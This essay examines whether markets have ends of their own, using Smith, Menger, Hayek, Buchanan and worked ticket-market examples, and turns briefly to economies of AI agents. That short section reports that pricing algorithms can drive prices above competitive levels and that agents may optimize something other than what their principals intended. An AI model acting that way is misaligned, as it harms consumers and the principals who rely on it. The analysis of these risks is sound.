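# Whether markets have ends of their own, and what that implies for economies of AI agents

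## What it could mean for a market to have an end

A market is an institution in which people or organizations exchange goods and services, usually for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) distinguishes this kind of exchange, which people enter out of self-interest, from gift exchange, which they use to build relationships. A baker who wants an income and a customer who wants bread need no further aim to trade. Yet economists, politicians and journalists often write as if markets had aims beyond those of the people in them. They say that the market seeks efficiency or pursues growth. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such statements can be literally true. The dispute now has practical importance because AI systems have begun to buy, sell and bargain on people's behalf.

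The classic text is Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Adam Smith argues against duties and prohibitions on imports. He considers a merchant with capital to invest. If profits are roughly equal, the merchant prefers to keep his money near home, where he can watch over it and knows whom to trust. He also invests in whatever line of business yields the most valuable product, because his profit rises with that value. Smith held that a society's annual revenue is the exchangeable value of everything its industry produces in a year, so merchants who each seek the largest profit together make that revenue as large as they can. Each intends only his own gain, and an invisible hand leads him "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

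It is unclear whose end this is. It cannot be the merchant's, since Smith has just denied that he intends it, or the hand's, since the hand is a figure of speech. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith* (2022) identifies the end as the public interest. Smith does use that phrase, but his argument establishes a larger annual revenue, which serves the public interest only on further assumptions, for instance about who receives it. Even with those assumptions, an end seems to need somebody who has it. That could be the public, the lawgiver whom Smith hoped to persuade, Smith himself or, more strangely, the market. Alternatively, "end" may mean only "outcome" here.

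### Three buyers and three sellers

A market small enough to work out by hand makes these readings easier to tell apart. This one is a smaller version, with different numbers, of an exercise about football tickets in *Unit 8 Supply and demand* of CORE Econ's free online textbook. Ada, Ben and Cleo each want a ticket, and Dan, Eve and Finn each have one. Ada would pay up to $10, Ben up to $8 and Cleo up to $6. Dan would sell for $3 or more, Eve for $5 or more and Finn for $7 or more. These limits are called reservation prices: the highest price a buyer can pay, or the lowest a seller can accept, without being worse off from the trade.

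The price is the amount the buyer pays for a ticket. If Ada buys Dan's ticket for $6.50, she gains $3.50, the difference between what the ticket is worth to her and what she paid. Dan also gains $3.50, the difference between what he received and what the ticket is worth to him. Their gains from trade total $7. At a price of $9, the total would still be $7, but Ada would gain $1 and Dan $6.

Suppose next that everyone trades at a single price and takes it as given. This is an idealization with only six people; economists have much larger markets in mind. At $9 all three sellers would sell, but only Ada would buy. At $4 all three buyers would buy, but only Dan would sell. At any price between $6 and $7, Ada and Ben want to buy, and Dan and Eve want to sell. Such a price and the resulting trades form a competitive equilibrium, in which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer.

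Three trades are also possible if the six bargain in pairs. Ada might pay Finn $8.50, Ben might pay Eve $6.50 and Cleo might pay Dan $4.50.

| Trader | Reservation price | Gain at a single price of $6.50 | Gain from bargaining in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (buyer) | $10 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| Ben (buyer) | $8 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cleo (buyer) | $6 | no trade | $1.50 |
| Dan (seller) | $3 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
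| Eve (seller) | $5 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Finn (seller) | $7 | no trade | $1.50 |
| Total | | $10 | $9 |

The bargained outcome wastes a dollar of possible gain, though many people would call it fairer. Cleo now holds a ticket worth $6 to her, while Finn has sold one worth $7 to him. If Finn buys Cleo's ticket for $6.50, each is 50 cents better off and nobody loses. An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The equilibrium meets that condition, but the outcome of the three bargained trades does not. After Finn's purchase, Ada, Ben and Finn hold the tickets, as in the equilibrium, and the total gain is again $10, but Cleo and Finn now gain $2 each and the other four $1.50 each. Efficiency therefore determines who ends up with the tickets in this example, but not how the money is divided. CORE Econ likewise warns that an allocation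 with the largest total gain need not be fair or the best one for everybody.

The efficiency of the equilibrium also depends on conditions that CORE Econ lists: many buyers and sellers of identical goods, traders who take prices as given, contracts that cover everything the parties care about and that courts can enforce cheaply, and no externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of a trade that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose each visiting supporter who gets a ticket causes trouble that costs the people living near the ground $4. Ada's purchase from Dan still produces a net gain, because it brings the two of them $7. Ben's purchase from Eve brings them only $3, which is a net loss once the neighbours are counted, but it goes ahead because neither Ben nor Eve pays the $4.

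CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* works through a larger case, an imaginary Caribbean island whose banana growers use a pesticide that kills fish. Bananas sell for $400 a ton on the world market. The growers produce 80,000 tons a year, the output at which one more ton would cost them as much as it brings in. The last of those tons also costs the fishermen $275 in lost catch. The Pareto-efficient output is 38,000 tons.

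### Five senses of "the market pursues X"

Someone who asserts that a market pursues efficiency, or growth, or anything else, may mean any of at least five things.

The weakest meaning is that X is a *result* of the market, something the market brings about whether or not anything aims at it. Commuters who all set out at eight cause a traffic jam. The ticket market's results include two tickets changing hands and Cleo staying at home. Calling one of these an end adds very little to saying that it happened. The result may still be worth explaining, and an invisible-hand explanation traces an orderly pattern to the actions of many people, none of whom intended it.

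A *maximand* is a quantity that the outcome in fact maximizes or minimizes, as if someone had optimized it. A free-floating soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface for the air it holds, though no part of it calculates that shape. In the ticket market without externalities, the equilibrium maximizes the traders' total gain. It does not maximize the number of trades, since there are two where three were possible, and it does not make the gains as equal as they could be. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes a similar way of speaking among biologists, who explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the rats know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. Such an explanation may be a good guide to what evolution has favoured even if no rat has ever had that thought. Saying that the market maximizes the gains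 from trade may be useful in the same way.

A *regulated state* is one that the market returns to after a disturbance, because departures from it set off correcting changes. Similarly, a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down. When tickets cost $9, two sellers cannot find a buyer and have reason to ask for less. When tickets cost $4, two buyers go without and have reason to offer more. CORE Econ describes the same process in a sale of second-hand textbooks where supply equals demand at $8. Students who ask $10 attract few buyers and lower their price, while those who ask $5 face a queue and realize they could charge more.

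Self-correction of this kind does not by itself amount to having a goal, although a school of philosophers influenced by cybernetics, the theory of control systems, thought roughly that it did. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out the two signs they relied on. A system shows plasticity if it can reach the state from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence if it compensates for disturbances. The kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90% show both, but so does the marble in its bowl, which nobody thinks has a goal. Greater complexity alone would not give it one. Bedau observes that hanging a pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature adds variables that govern its motion without making it more goal-directed. He concludes that a test must refer to value to distinguish goal-directed systems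 from others. A price that comes back from both $9 and $4 shows plasticity and persistence, so we cannot tell from those signs alone whether a market resembles the kidney or the marble.

An *assigned purpose* is one that people outside the trading give a market when they design, justify or judge it. A stone on a desk has an assigned purpose if somebody put it there to hold papers down. A book sale has one if a student union organizes it so that poorer students can afford their courses, whatever the sellers want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a general version of this idea in thinkers as different as Hegel, Mill, Keynes and Rawls, who welcomed markets as instruments but wanted politics to decide their purpose and limits.

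The strongest reading is that X is an *agent's goal*, which a system represents and pursues as its own. A commuter wants to be at work by nine, hears that the train is not running and takes the bus. She changes her route because she has the goal in mind and sees another way to reach it. Okasha remarks that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, and an assigned purpose differs from a goal in a similar way. For the ticket market to have the largest total gain as its goal, something about the market as a whole, not just Ada's or Finn's private plans, would have to represent that total and steer the trades towards it.

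A claim that is true in one of these senses can be false in another. Two trades are a result of the ticket market at equilibrium, but the number of trades is not its maximand. If a clerk collects six sealed reservation prices and hands out the tickets to maximize the total gain, that total is a maximand but not a regulated state, because nothing in the arrangement would correct a mistake by the clerk. On the banana island, if a storm cuts output to 60,000 tons, another ton costs the growers about $350 and sells for $400, so they expand until output is back at 80,000. That output is a regulated state even if nobody gave the market the purpose of reaching it, and the fishermen would not have chosen it. The book sale has an assigned purpose but apparently no goal.

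A purpose can also exist without the intended result. Smith's lawgiver imposes duties on imports intending to raise the nation's revenue, but Smith argues that they lower it.

Nobody denies that markets have results, or that people assign purposes to them. The dispute is over the other three senses, and over what follows from each. Many economists hold that a competitive market maximizes something under the right conditions. Others reply that those conditions never hold exactly, or that nobody ought to want what the market maximizes. Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan, two economists who defended markets, denied that a market has any end beyond the separate ends of the people who trade in it. Philosophers who believe that a firm or a state can be an agent in its own right also face the question of whether a market has enough internal organization to be one. These positions do not correspond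 neatly to approval or disapproval of markets, since a person can admire markets because they impose no common end, or believe that they have an end and deplore it.

### When the traders are AI agents

An agent economy is a market in which AI agents buy, sell or bargain with one another, for people or firms or on their own account. An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that takes a general instruction and then plans and carries out the steps itself. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. The economics site Knowledge Problem imagines a household whose agent buys electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating, so that the family wakes to a warm house and a lower bill. If every house in the street has such an agent, each does exactly what its family asked, and the cheap rate starts at midnight, all the cars may begin to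 charge at once and overload the local cable, an outcome that no family requested and no agent had as its objective. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review evidence from experiments and real markets that pricing algorithms working independently of one another can set prices above the competitive level. They also note that an agent may not be optimizing what its principal intended, since nobody can write down in advance everything a person would want. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, treat this as a new form of the old problem of getting an employee or a broker to serve the client's interest. Agents that did exactly what their principals intended would solve that problem, but together they could still overload the cable.

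## Invisible-hand explanations and what they show about ends

The families in that street overload a cable and Smith's merchants enlarge the nation's revenue, but nobody intended either outcome. People have been tempted to call only the merchants' outcome an end. Smith used the word himself, and readers still disagree about whose end he meant.

### Whose end did Smith mean?

Smith wrote of an invisible hand three times. In an essay on the history of astronomy, published after his death, the hand is Jupiter's, and Smith is describing the superstition of people who attributed thunder and storms to gods. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), his book on ethics, describes a proud landlord who looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest. His stomach holds no more than a peasant's, so the rest goes to the people who cook his dinner, run his household and make the trinkets he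 likes. Smith concluded that an invisible hand leads the rich to share out the necessities of life almost as equally as if everyone owned the same amount of land. The passage about merchants followed in 1776.

In the landlord passage, Smith mentions Providence and nature, two possible owners of the end that are absent from the merchant passage. He writes that Providence did not forget the poor when it divided the earth among a few masters, and that nature keeps people industrious by deceiving them into overrating wealth. If God arranged human vanity so that it would feed the poor, then feeding them is God's end. Elsewhere in the same book, Smith compares living bodies to a watch. The wheels could not show the hour better if they intended to, yet everyone attributes the intention to the watchmaker. Smith thought people forget this distinction when they consider the mind, and mistake God's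 wisdom for human wisdom when natural impulses lead them to an end that reason would recommend.

The history of the phrase lends some support to a religious reading. Harrison (2011), in *Adam Smith and the History of the Invisible Hand*, finds that writers before Smith used it mostly for God's hidden control of history and nature. Hugh Binning, a seventeenth-century preacher who taught philosophy at Glasgow, wrote that an invisible hand leads men and beasts who think they are going about their own business. In 1762 the editors of a Glasgow edition of Calvin replaced the old translation's reference to the secret stirring of God's hand with "invisible hand", presumably because readers now knew that phrase better. Harrison infers that Smith's first readers would have thought of God, but he is more cautious about what Smith himself believed.

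Others doubt that Smith meant the phrase so seriously. Rothschild, in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, argues that Smith thought of the hand as "an ironic but useful joke". Cremaschi (2017), in *Adam Smith's irony and the Invisible Hand*, goes further and reads the joke as aimed at all the invisible entities that people imagine. This reading fits Smith's passage about Jupiter better than the one about the landlord. The Fraser Institute takes the end to be the public interest, which makes it society's end.

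None of these readings gives the market an end of its own. If God arranged matters, the market has a purpose, but God assigned it from outside the market. If the end is the public interest, the public benefits from the merchants' dealings, but it does not follow that those dealings aim at anything. If Smith was joking, there is a result but no end. His economic argument is the same on every reading. He also wrote only that a merchant who pursues his own interest "frequently" promotes society's, not that he always does.

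### The form of the explanation

Without the theology, the invisible hand is a way of explaining social patterns. Nozick named this kind of explanation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and restated the idea twenty years later in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994). The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit published the first detailed analysis of it in 1978. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) sets out her account and tries to repair it.

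Her analysis first requires that the thing being explained be a social pattern or institution that looks as if somebody designed it. Cleo's staying at home without a ticket does not qualify, but the banking system does, because a newcomer might well ask who thought of it.

The explanation then describes how individual actions add up to the pattern. It begins before the pattern exists, with people who have ordinary wants and beliefs in some specified situation. They act sensibly, their actions change the situation, and they or others act sensibly again. Ullmann-Margalit required every stage to sound like the normal course of events, with no strokes of genius or luck. Curren objects that a story may sound normal without explaining anything. He wants the explanation to identify what takes people from one stage to the next, and proposes principles of rationality, such as the principle that people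 normally do what they believe is the best way to get what they want.

Ullmann-Margalit added the condition that the people involved neither foresee the overall pattern nor intend it. This is probably too strict. Curren points out that a farmer may correctly foresee the price of beets, and may even try to push it to that level, without having any power over it. Curren would exclude only cases where a person or group has the foresight, the will and the power to bring the pattern about. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, allows still more cases. She takes one from Marx, in which European governments believed gold made nations rich and founded colonies to get it, but the wealth they wanted came from the trade that followed. She also discusses John Searle's imaginary business-school graduates, who have read Smith and each pursue profit as the best way to help humanity. On her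 view, an invisible hand can still be at work among them if each acts separately and they do not regard the outcome as something they are doing together. This seems right, since otherwise a market would stop being an example once enough of its traders understood economics.

Ullmann-Margalit distinguished explanations of how a pattern arises from explanations of why it persists. The process just described, which she called aggregate, explains how the pattern arises. A functional-evolutionary explanation shows why it persists through something like natural selection, in which the arrangements that serve their roles well in a society are the ones that last. In an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, the rain ceremonies of the Hopi may have lasted because they regularly brought a scattered people together. Curren notes that Ullmann-Margalit did not keep to this division, because she also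 said that aggregate explanations show why patterns last. In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) argues that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners have confused the two models. Knowing how an institution arose is not enough to show that it has survived a test.

Nozick instead divides the processes into filters, which remove whatever does not fit a pattern, and equilibrium processes, in which each part adjusts to the parts around it, as buyers and sellers do when the ticket price settles between $6 and $7. In his best-known example, people pay firms to protect them, one firm comes to dominate, and it turns by legitimate steps into a minimal state that nobody set out to found. The philosopher Gerald Gaus objects, as Tieffenbach reports, that a firm seeking a monopoly on authorizing force is too close to one trying to become a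 state.

### How barter could produce money

The nineteenth-century Austrian economist Carl Menger gave an example that is less open to this objection. Tieffenbach (2011), in *Invisible-hand Explanations*, quotes his claim that money came from neither an agreement nor legislation. Menger's account begins with barter, in which a potter who wants a knife must find someone who has a knife to spare and wants a pot. But goods differ in what Menger called their saleableness. On any given day far more people will accept salt than will accept a pot, so the potter has reason to trade her pots for salt, even if she already has plenty of it, because she can offer the salt to someone who has a knife.

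An example with invented numbers shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the potter meets villagers at random, one in twenty of them has a knife to spare, and one in twenty wants a pot. If having a spare knife and wanting a pot are unrelated, the chance that the next villager fits both descriptions is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400, so she needs 400 meetings on average. Suppose also that a quarter of the villagers have salt to spare and half would accept some.

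| Route from pot to knife | Average meetings to sell the pot | Average meetings to get the knife | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct barter | one exchange does both | one exchange does both | 400 |
| Through saddles, which 1 in 20 has and 1 in 20 wants | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Through salt, which 1 in 4 has and 1 in 2 accepts | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Through salt, once everyone carries and accepts it | 20 | 20 | 40 |

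Because the potter now accepts salt whether or not she needs it, a saddler who carries some has one more person to trade with. Menger expected a few shrewd traders to notice the advantage first and others to copy their success. The more people accept salt, the more reason the rest have to accept it, until everybody does and salt is money. Nobody needs the idea of money beforehand, because people only have to want things such as a knife and notice what others will accept.

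Salt remains money for the same reason, since a villager who stops using it goes back to 400 meetings. This can happen even if salt isn't the best money the village could have. Silver would survive the rain better, but a trader who switches to silver while hardly anyone else accepts it makes trading harder for herself.

Menger's account may be wrong about how a particular currency began. Perhaps a king decreed it. Tieffenbach describes two ways of defending the explanation, neither of which shows that money actually began that way. Some philosophers say the explanation shows that money is resilient, because traders would have had reason to use it without the decree and would keep using it if the king stopped supporting it. Tieffenbach prefers to say that it shows which elements money needs to work, and that a king is not one of them.

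### From "useful and unintended" to "the market's end"

It is easy to slide from Menger's story to the thought that the market was aiming at money all along. Written out, the reasoning would have to be something like this:

1. Money arose from the actions of many traders, none of whom intended it.
2. Money is useful to the traders in general.
3. A useful pattern that none of the participants intended must still be somebody's or something's end.
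4. If it is not the end of any participant, it is the end of the market.
5. Therefore money is an end of the market.

It is plausible that nobody intended the pattern in the case of early money, but less so for many modern markets. Nozick mentions deliberate efforts in his own day to establish markets in countries that had none. Traders in such a market may be unaware of a pattern that its founders set it up to produce. That end belongs to the founders, which leaves no separate end to attribute to the market.

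Money probably benefits nearly everyone who uses it, but it will be harder to show that some other market outcomes benefit nearly everyone involved. Wilson and Gowdy (2014), in *Human ultrasociality and the invisible hand*, argue from evolutionary theory that self-interested behaviour does not reliably serve the common good.

The weakest point is the claim that a useful, unintended pattern must be an end of something. Nozick insists that "invisible hand" is a descriptive notion, not a normative one, and it is easy to find harmful patterns with explanations of exactly the same form. Ullmann-Margalit's story of banking begins with goldsmiths who stored other people's gold, noticed that the owners seldom all came for it at once, and lent most of it out. Bank runs originate in the same practice. Suppose a hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank, which keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000.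 The bank will recover the loans in full if it waits, but could sell them for only $4,000 today. If the depositors stay calm, they all get their money. If they all come today, the bank can pay only sixty of them, and the other forty get nothing. Anyone who expects a rush therefore has good reason to get there early, and if all hundred depositors reason this way, they destroy the bank without intending to.

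The economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which Curren describes, is just as simple. Schelling placed 35 white and 35 black residents at random along a line of 70 houses. Each was content unless their own colour was in the minority among the occupants of their house and the four houses on each side. Discontented residents moved to the nearest place where they would be content. After two rounds of moves everybody was content, and the residents had sorted themselves into six segregated clusters. They could all have been content without segregation. If black and white residents had alternated along the whole line, no one would have been in a local minority or had a reason to move.

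If an invisible-hand explanation of a pattern were enough to show that the pattern is an end, segregation would be one of the housing market's ends and insolvency would be one of banking's. A defender may limit the premise to useful patterns, but then money differs from a bank run in how it affects people, not in the process that produced it. Usefulness without intention does not establish an end either, since rain is useful to farmers and we do not conclude that good harvests are an end of the weather.

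A case that Tieffenbach takes from John Millar, a follower of Smith, makes the difficulty worse. Millar held that slavery declined in medieval Europe because it had become too expensive. Owners could cheaply supervise a few slaves kept near the house. When conquests brought more slaves, whom the owners had to house further away, paying them to work became cheaper than forcing them. On this account, no law or moral awakening was necessary. But the owners had been looking for the cheapest labour all along. Anyone who says that abolition was the market's end therefore has to explain what its end was when the same calculation favoured slavery.

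Showing that an outcome was no participant's end does not show that it was the market's end, since it may have been no one's. Curren concludes that social arrangements have no reasons of their own, and that the reasons sustaining them belong to the people who take part in them or who could interfere but don't. This conclusion may be too hasty for a firm or a state, which has procedures for forming plans and acting on them, but Menger's village has no such procedures for choosing its money.

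An invisible-hand explanation therefore shows that a pattern is a result. Sometimes it also shows that the pattern is a regulated state, as with the salt, where anyone who drifts from the custom has reason to return to it.

### Patterns that persist because they are useful

A defender of the view that markets have ends has a stronger argument than this. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain why hearts exist, so many philosophers and biologists call it the heart's function and the noise a by-product. Some social patterns may likewise exist partly because of what they do. If money persists because it is useful, then its usefulness is part of why it exists, and calling money a mere result of people's shopping omits that part of the explanation.

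A pattern's persistence is not enough to show this. Curren's example is the high number of handgun murders in the United States. Frightened people buy guns and hide them badly, and burglars steal them, so criminals acquire weapons that the police cannot trace to them. The resulting violence frightens more people into buying guns. The cycle maintains itself but is of no use to society.

According to Curren, someone who says that an arrangement survives because of its function must show that it contributes to social well-being. They must also show either that it did so in the past or how one function gave way to another, and that rival arrangements disappeared because they did the job less well. He doubts that anyone has shown this for the Hopi ceremonies, including that they displaced other ceremonies that were worse at holding the group together. Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous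 Order*, has a similar worry about law. Prices coordinate people's plans in a market, but no equally obvious mechanism improves a legal system, which may survive for centuries and still be a dead end.

Whom the pattern benefits also matters. *The Evolution of the Market*, an essay on Friedrich Hayek, notes that a rule spreads when each person does better by following it, given what others do, but that its effect on the group may be quite different. Suppose that people who live by farming and fishing begin to trade with a commercial neighbour. Those who trade prosper and the others copy them, even if the new demand for fish eventually empties the sea. The essay adds that deadly viruses also replicate well, so the spread of a rule doesn't show that it is good for the group.

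Applied to money, this suggests a test, which is to look at cases where the interest of each trader differs from the interest of all of them and see which of the two the pattern follows. In the imaginary village, it follows the interest of each. The villagers stay with salt, although all of them would be better off with silver, because no one gains by switching alone. Salt persists because it is useful to the person who accepts it, and its benefit to the village as a whole adds nothing to the explanation. The claim that money exists because it serves the group would be supported if there were many villages with different moneys, and some died out or adopted their neighbours' money because their own was poor.

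Curren would object even then, arguing that an arrangement which survives such a contest does so either through the uncoordinated actions of individuals or because someone planned it, so that selection adds nothing to the explanation. Nozick gives a reason to disagree. Suppose that a pattern arises at random in some societies and that every society without it perishes. The filter then explains why all the surviving societies have the pattern, which no account of the individuals in any one of them would explain. This seems correct, and it would give the pattern a function, much as pumping blood is the function of the heart. That function would still not be an agent's goal, because a filter does not have to represent what it selects. The most familiar economic filter closes unprofitable firms, so it selects for profit, which may or may not be useful to anybody else.

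## The case that a market has no end of its own

Even a pattern that survives because it is useful has at most a function. Friedrich Hayek thought it was a mistake to look for a market's purpose at all, and James Buchanan thought other admirers of spontaneous order had conceded too much to people who look for one.

### Economy and catallaxy

Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, distinguished two ways the activities of many people can fit together. In an organization, somebody arranges the parts according to a plan, as the head of a hospital does when she assigns nurses to wards. In a spontaneous order, people follow some common rules and adjust to one another, and nobody arranges the whole. Hayek compared this to growing a crystal, where a chemist can create the conditions for the crystal to form but cannot put each molecule in its place. He thought the division of labour in a market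 was an order of this kind, which forms afresh every day as people respond to events that most of them never hear about.

The wish to earn more isn't enough to produce a good order, because people could also act on it by stealing. In Hayek's account, traders therefore also have to obey legal and moral rules. The law determines which things each person may use, and each person decides what to use them for.

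Hayek (1968), in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, argued that an organization always has an end its members must serve, while an order that nobody deliberately made has no purpose, although people may use it for many purposes, including conflicting ones. He complained that economists used the word "economy" for both kinds of arrangement. Strictly, a household or a firm is an economy because it uses its resources for a single ranked set of ends. A market connects many such economies but has no ranking of its own. Hayek called it a catallaxy, from a Greek verb that meant to exchange, to admit someone to the community, and to turn an enemy into a friend.

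If a family has two tickets for the match and three children who want to go, the parents have to decide whose wish comes first. Nobody has to rank the wishes of the six people in the ticket market. Ada may want to see her brother play and Dan may need his train fare home, but they can trade without knowing each other's reasons, let alone agreeing on which matters more.

Hayek's argument that the market has no purpose because nobody made it is weak. A stone can serve as a paperweight although nobody made it, and a chemist who grows a crystal for a watch has a purpose for it even though the molecules arrange themselves. Hayek accepted that people may deliberately impose the rules from which a spontaneous order forms, so he could hardly deny that they might have a reason for imposing them.

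Hayek's argument from ignorance is better. A critic who says that a market has failed because it supplies too much perfume and too little milk seems to need a ranking of everyone's ends. Hayek held that neither the participants nor the economists who study them have such a ranking, because nobody knows all of those ends. He also turned against Lionel Robbins's definition of economics as the study of using scarce means for given ends, which he would once have defended, because in a catallaxy the ends are not given to anybody.

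Hayek sometimes writes as if strangers had a common ranking of ends that nobody could discover, and sometimes as if they had no common ranking. A market might serve an unknown ranking very well without anyone being able to tell, but it can't serve one that doesn't exist. It is more plausible that six strangers outside a football ground have no common ranking.

But people can judge a market without ranking everyone's ends. A telephone company can count failed calls without knowing why its customers call one another. When Finn buys Cleo's ticket for $6.50, we can say that both are better off by their own standards without deciding whose plans for Saturday matter more. Pareto efficiency requires each person to have a ranking, but they don't have to share one. It is a modest standard. According to a European University Institute summary of another of Hayek's lectures, a catallaxy is not guaranteed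 to satisfy the needs people might regard as more important. Cleo may care more about the match than Ada does but have less money.

### What competition "aims at"

Hayek adopted a modest standard of his own in the same 1968 essay. He opened the essay by blaming much of the confusion in political thought on words that suggest personal explanations of social institutions, yet he later wrote that competition "aims at" a state in which producers make whatever they make at the lowest possible cost. He also mentioned the "maximisation" of the total product, putting the word in quotation marks, and said that luck partly determines each person's share so that the total can be as large as possible.

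Perhaps "aims at" was a slip. The summary at the front of the pamphlet, which Hayek approved, says only that competition "tends to minimise the cost of production", and the argument works equally well with that wording. Low cost would then be a result of competition, not its aim. A baker who can make a loaf for $2 takes customers from one who charges $3, and neither has to care about the cost of bread in general. Hayek had described the same outcome in 1964 without suggesting that competition aimed at it.

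It is also unclear what maximizing the total product would mean. Hayek's standard is that no other known method would give people more of whatever mix of goods they end up producing. An economy that produces 100 loaves and 10 pairs of boots may meet this standard, and so may one that produces 60 loaves and 20 pairs, but the standard doesn't determine which is better. Hayek does mention maximizing output relative to individual preferences, but he doesn't say how to combine the preferences of people who, by his own account, share no ranking of ends.

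His sentence about luck is harder to treat as a description of a result. Hayek writes that "we" allow luck its part "in order to" enlarge the total, and "we" must be the people who choose or keep the rules of the market. Sugden (2024), in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, finds similar thoughts elsewhere in Hayek's work. In 1945 Hayek asked what problem we wish to solve when we try to construct a rational economic order, and answered that it was how to use knowledge scattered among many people. In his example, somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and existing users around the world economize on it without needing to know why. In 1976 he wrote that policy should aim to improve, equally for everyone, the chances that any unknown member of society will achieve their own unknown purposes. Sugden compares this to reverse engineering, because Hayek explained the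 market order as the solution to a problem even though he did not believe that anyone had designed it.

The best reading is therefore that Hayek gave the market an assigned purpose, although a very abstract one. This is consistent with the rest of the essay if he meant to deny only that a market serves particular ends in a fixed order, such as houses before cars. It also fits his view of competition as a way of finding things out. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of another lecture from 1968, Hayek observes that it would be absurd to hold a sporting contest or offer a prize for poems if we already knew who would win. The organizers have a purpose even though they do not know the result. Similarly, when someone supports competition because it tends to reveal cheaper methods of production, the purpose belongs to the supporter rather than the market.

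Hayek also did not object to calling a market self-regulating. In a footnote he quotes the biologist Garrett Hardin, who credited Adam Smith with the idea of negative feedback, or self-correction. Hayek could accept that a market regulates some of its own states and still deny that it has goals.

### Buchanan's argument from choice

In "What Should Economists Do?" (1964), Buchanan wrote that market organization "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". He saw it as just the institutional form of the exchanges that people voluntarily make. He objected to economists who described the market as a kind of calculating machine, and he wanted them to start with exchange instead of the allocation of resources. In his example, Robinson Crusoe has to allocate his time and tools while he is alone on his island. Buchanan thought economics proper begins when Friday arrives and the two of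 them can gain by cooperating, even though their interests differ.

Taken literally, Buchanan's statement about means is too strong, since Ada uses the market as a means of getting a ticket. He presumably meant that the market is not a means to any end that the traders share. Sugden quotes him describing the wealth of nations as a valued by-product of a free society, a much cooler attitude than Hayek's. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx 2017) cites another passage in which Buchanan denied that the economy has any purpose, function or intent. Denying that it has a function requires a further argument, because a social pattern could acquire a function through selection without anyone intending it.

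Buchanan made his fullest argument in 1982 in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a reply to Norman Barry's essay on spontaneous order. Barry had remarked that such orders look like the work of an all-knowing designer. Buchanan observed that nearly everyone who teaches elementary economics has made a similar remark, and he thought it revealed a mistaken view of the market. If a designer with enough information could reach the same allocation as the market, then the allocation is a target that exists apart from the trading, and the market is only a convenient way to reach it.

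Economists represent a person's wants by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes that the person prefers. Buchanan denied that people carry complete functions of this kind into the market. With one unstated premise added at the start, his argument runs:

1. Whether an outcome is efficient depends on what the participants want and on the resources and methods available to them.
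2. The participants do not know what they will choose until they enter the process of trading.
3. The utility functions that they seem to maximize come into existence through those choices, and an observer can describe them only afterwards.
4. Before the trading, therefore, there is no fact about which outcome would be efficient.
5. So even an all-knowing designer could not know which outcome to aim at.
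6. Efficiency is therefore not an independent end to which the market could be a better or worse means.

In this example, the designer is the clerk with the six sealed reservation prices. Cleo writes $6 on her form, so the clerk gives her no ticket and leaves Finn with his. In an open market, she might have stood outside the ground, heard the singing and decided that she would pay up to $9. She would then have bought Finn's ticket for $7.50, while Ada and Ben bought from Dan and Eve as before. Measured by the values on the forms, this third trade reduces the total gain by $1, so the outcome is inefficient. But Cleo values the ticket more by the time trading ends, and measured by those final values the trade adds $2. The same three trades are then efficient, with a total gain of $12, compared with $10 under the clerk's allocation.

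### Discovery or creation?

An admirer of Hayek could reply that the market discovered how much Cleo liked football. In *The Market as a Creative Process*, Buchanan and Vanberg (1991) rejected the idea that markets work by discovery. They drew on work in physics and chemistry, especially Ilya Prigogine's on systems far from equilibrium, and described economic change as having no predetermined end. People can discover only what already exists. On their view, a market is more like a poetry prize, which can lead somebody to write a poem that would not otherwise have existed, than a race, which may reveal which runner is fastest.

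Buchanan and Vanberg (2002), in *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism*, explain this by separating reactive choices from creative ones. People make reactive choices when they adjust to a change in their circumstances, such as when a change in rainfall alters the resources they can use. A creative choice changes the conditions to which other people react. Suppose Cleo, who failed to get a ticket, puts up a screen in her garden and sells seats for $2. Ben may now prefer the garden to paying $8 for a stadium seat. Her idea has changed what he would pay, and the clerk could not have learned this from the morning's forms. If people can make choices like this, Buchanan and Vanberg argue, no scale of economic value exists independently of what people choose. We therefore can't rank a market and a planned economy by how much of the available value each delivers, and have to compare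 their rules instead, such as whether people are free to enter and leave an occupation.

In *Economics for a creative world*, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues draw on biology to argue that the set of possible states of an economy changes over time, so no laws determine how the economy will develop. If they are right, nobody can write down a function that ranks all the possible outcomes, because nobody can list them in advance.

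Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school to which Menger and Hayek also belonged, wanted to keep the idea of discovery. In his theory, entrepreneurs profit by noticing other people's mistakes. If consumers would pay much more for shoes than the materials and labour cost, the first person to notice can profit by making the shoes, which corrects the mistake. Kirzner argued that markets therefore tend to coordinate people's plans, even though they never reach equilibrium. Karen Vaughn explains that without some such tendency, Austrians who agreed with him would have lost their explanation of why a market is orderly.

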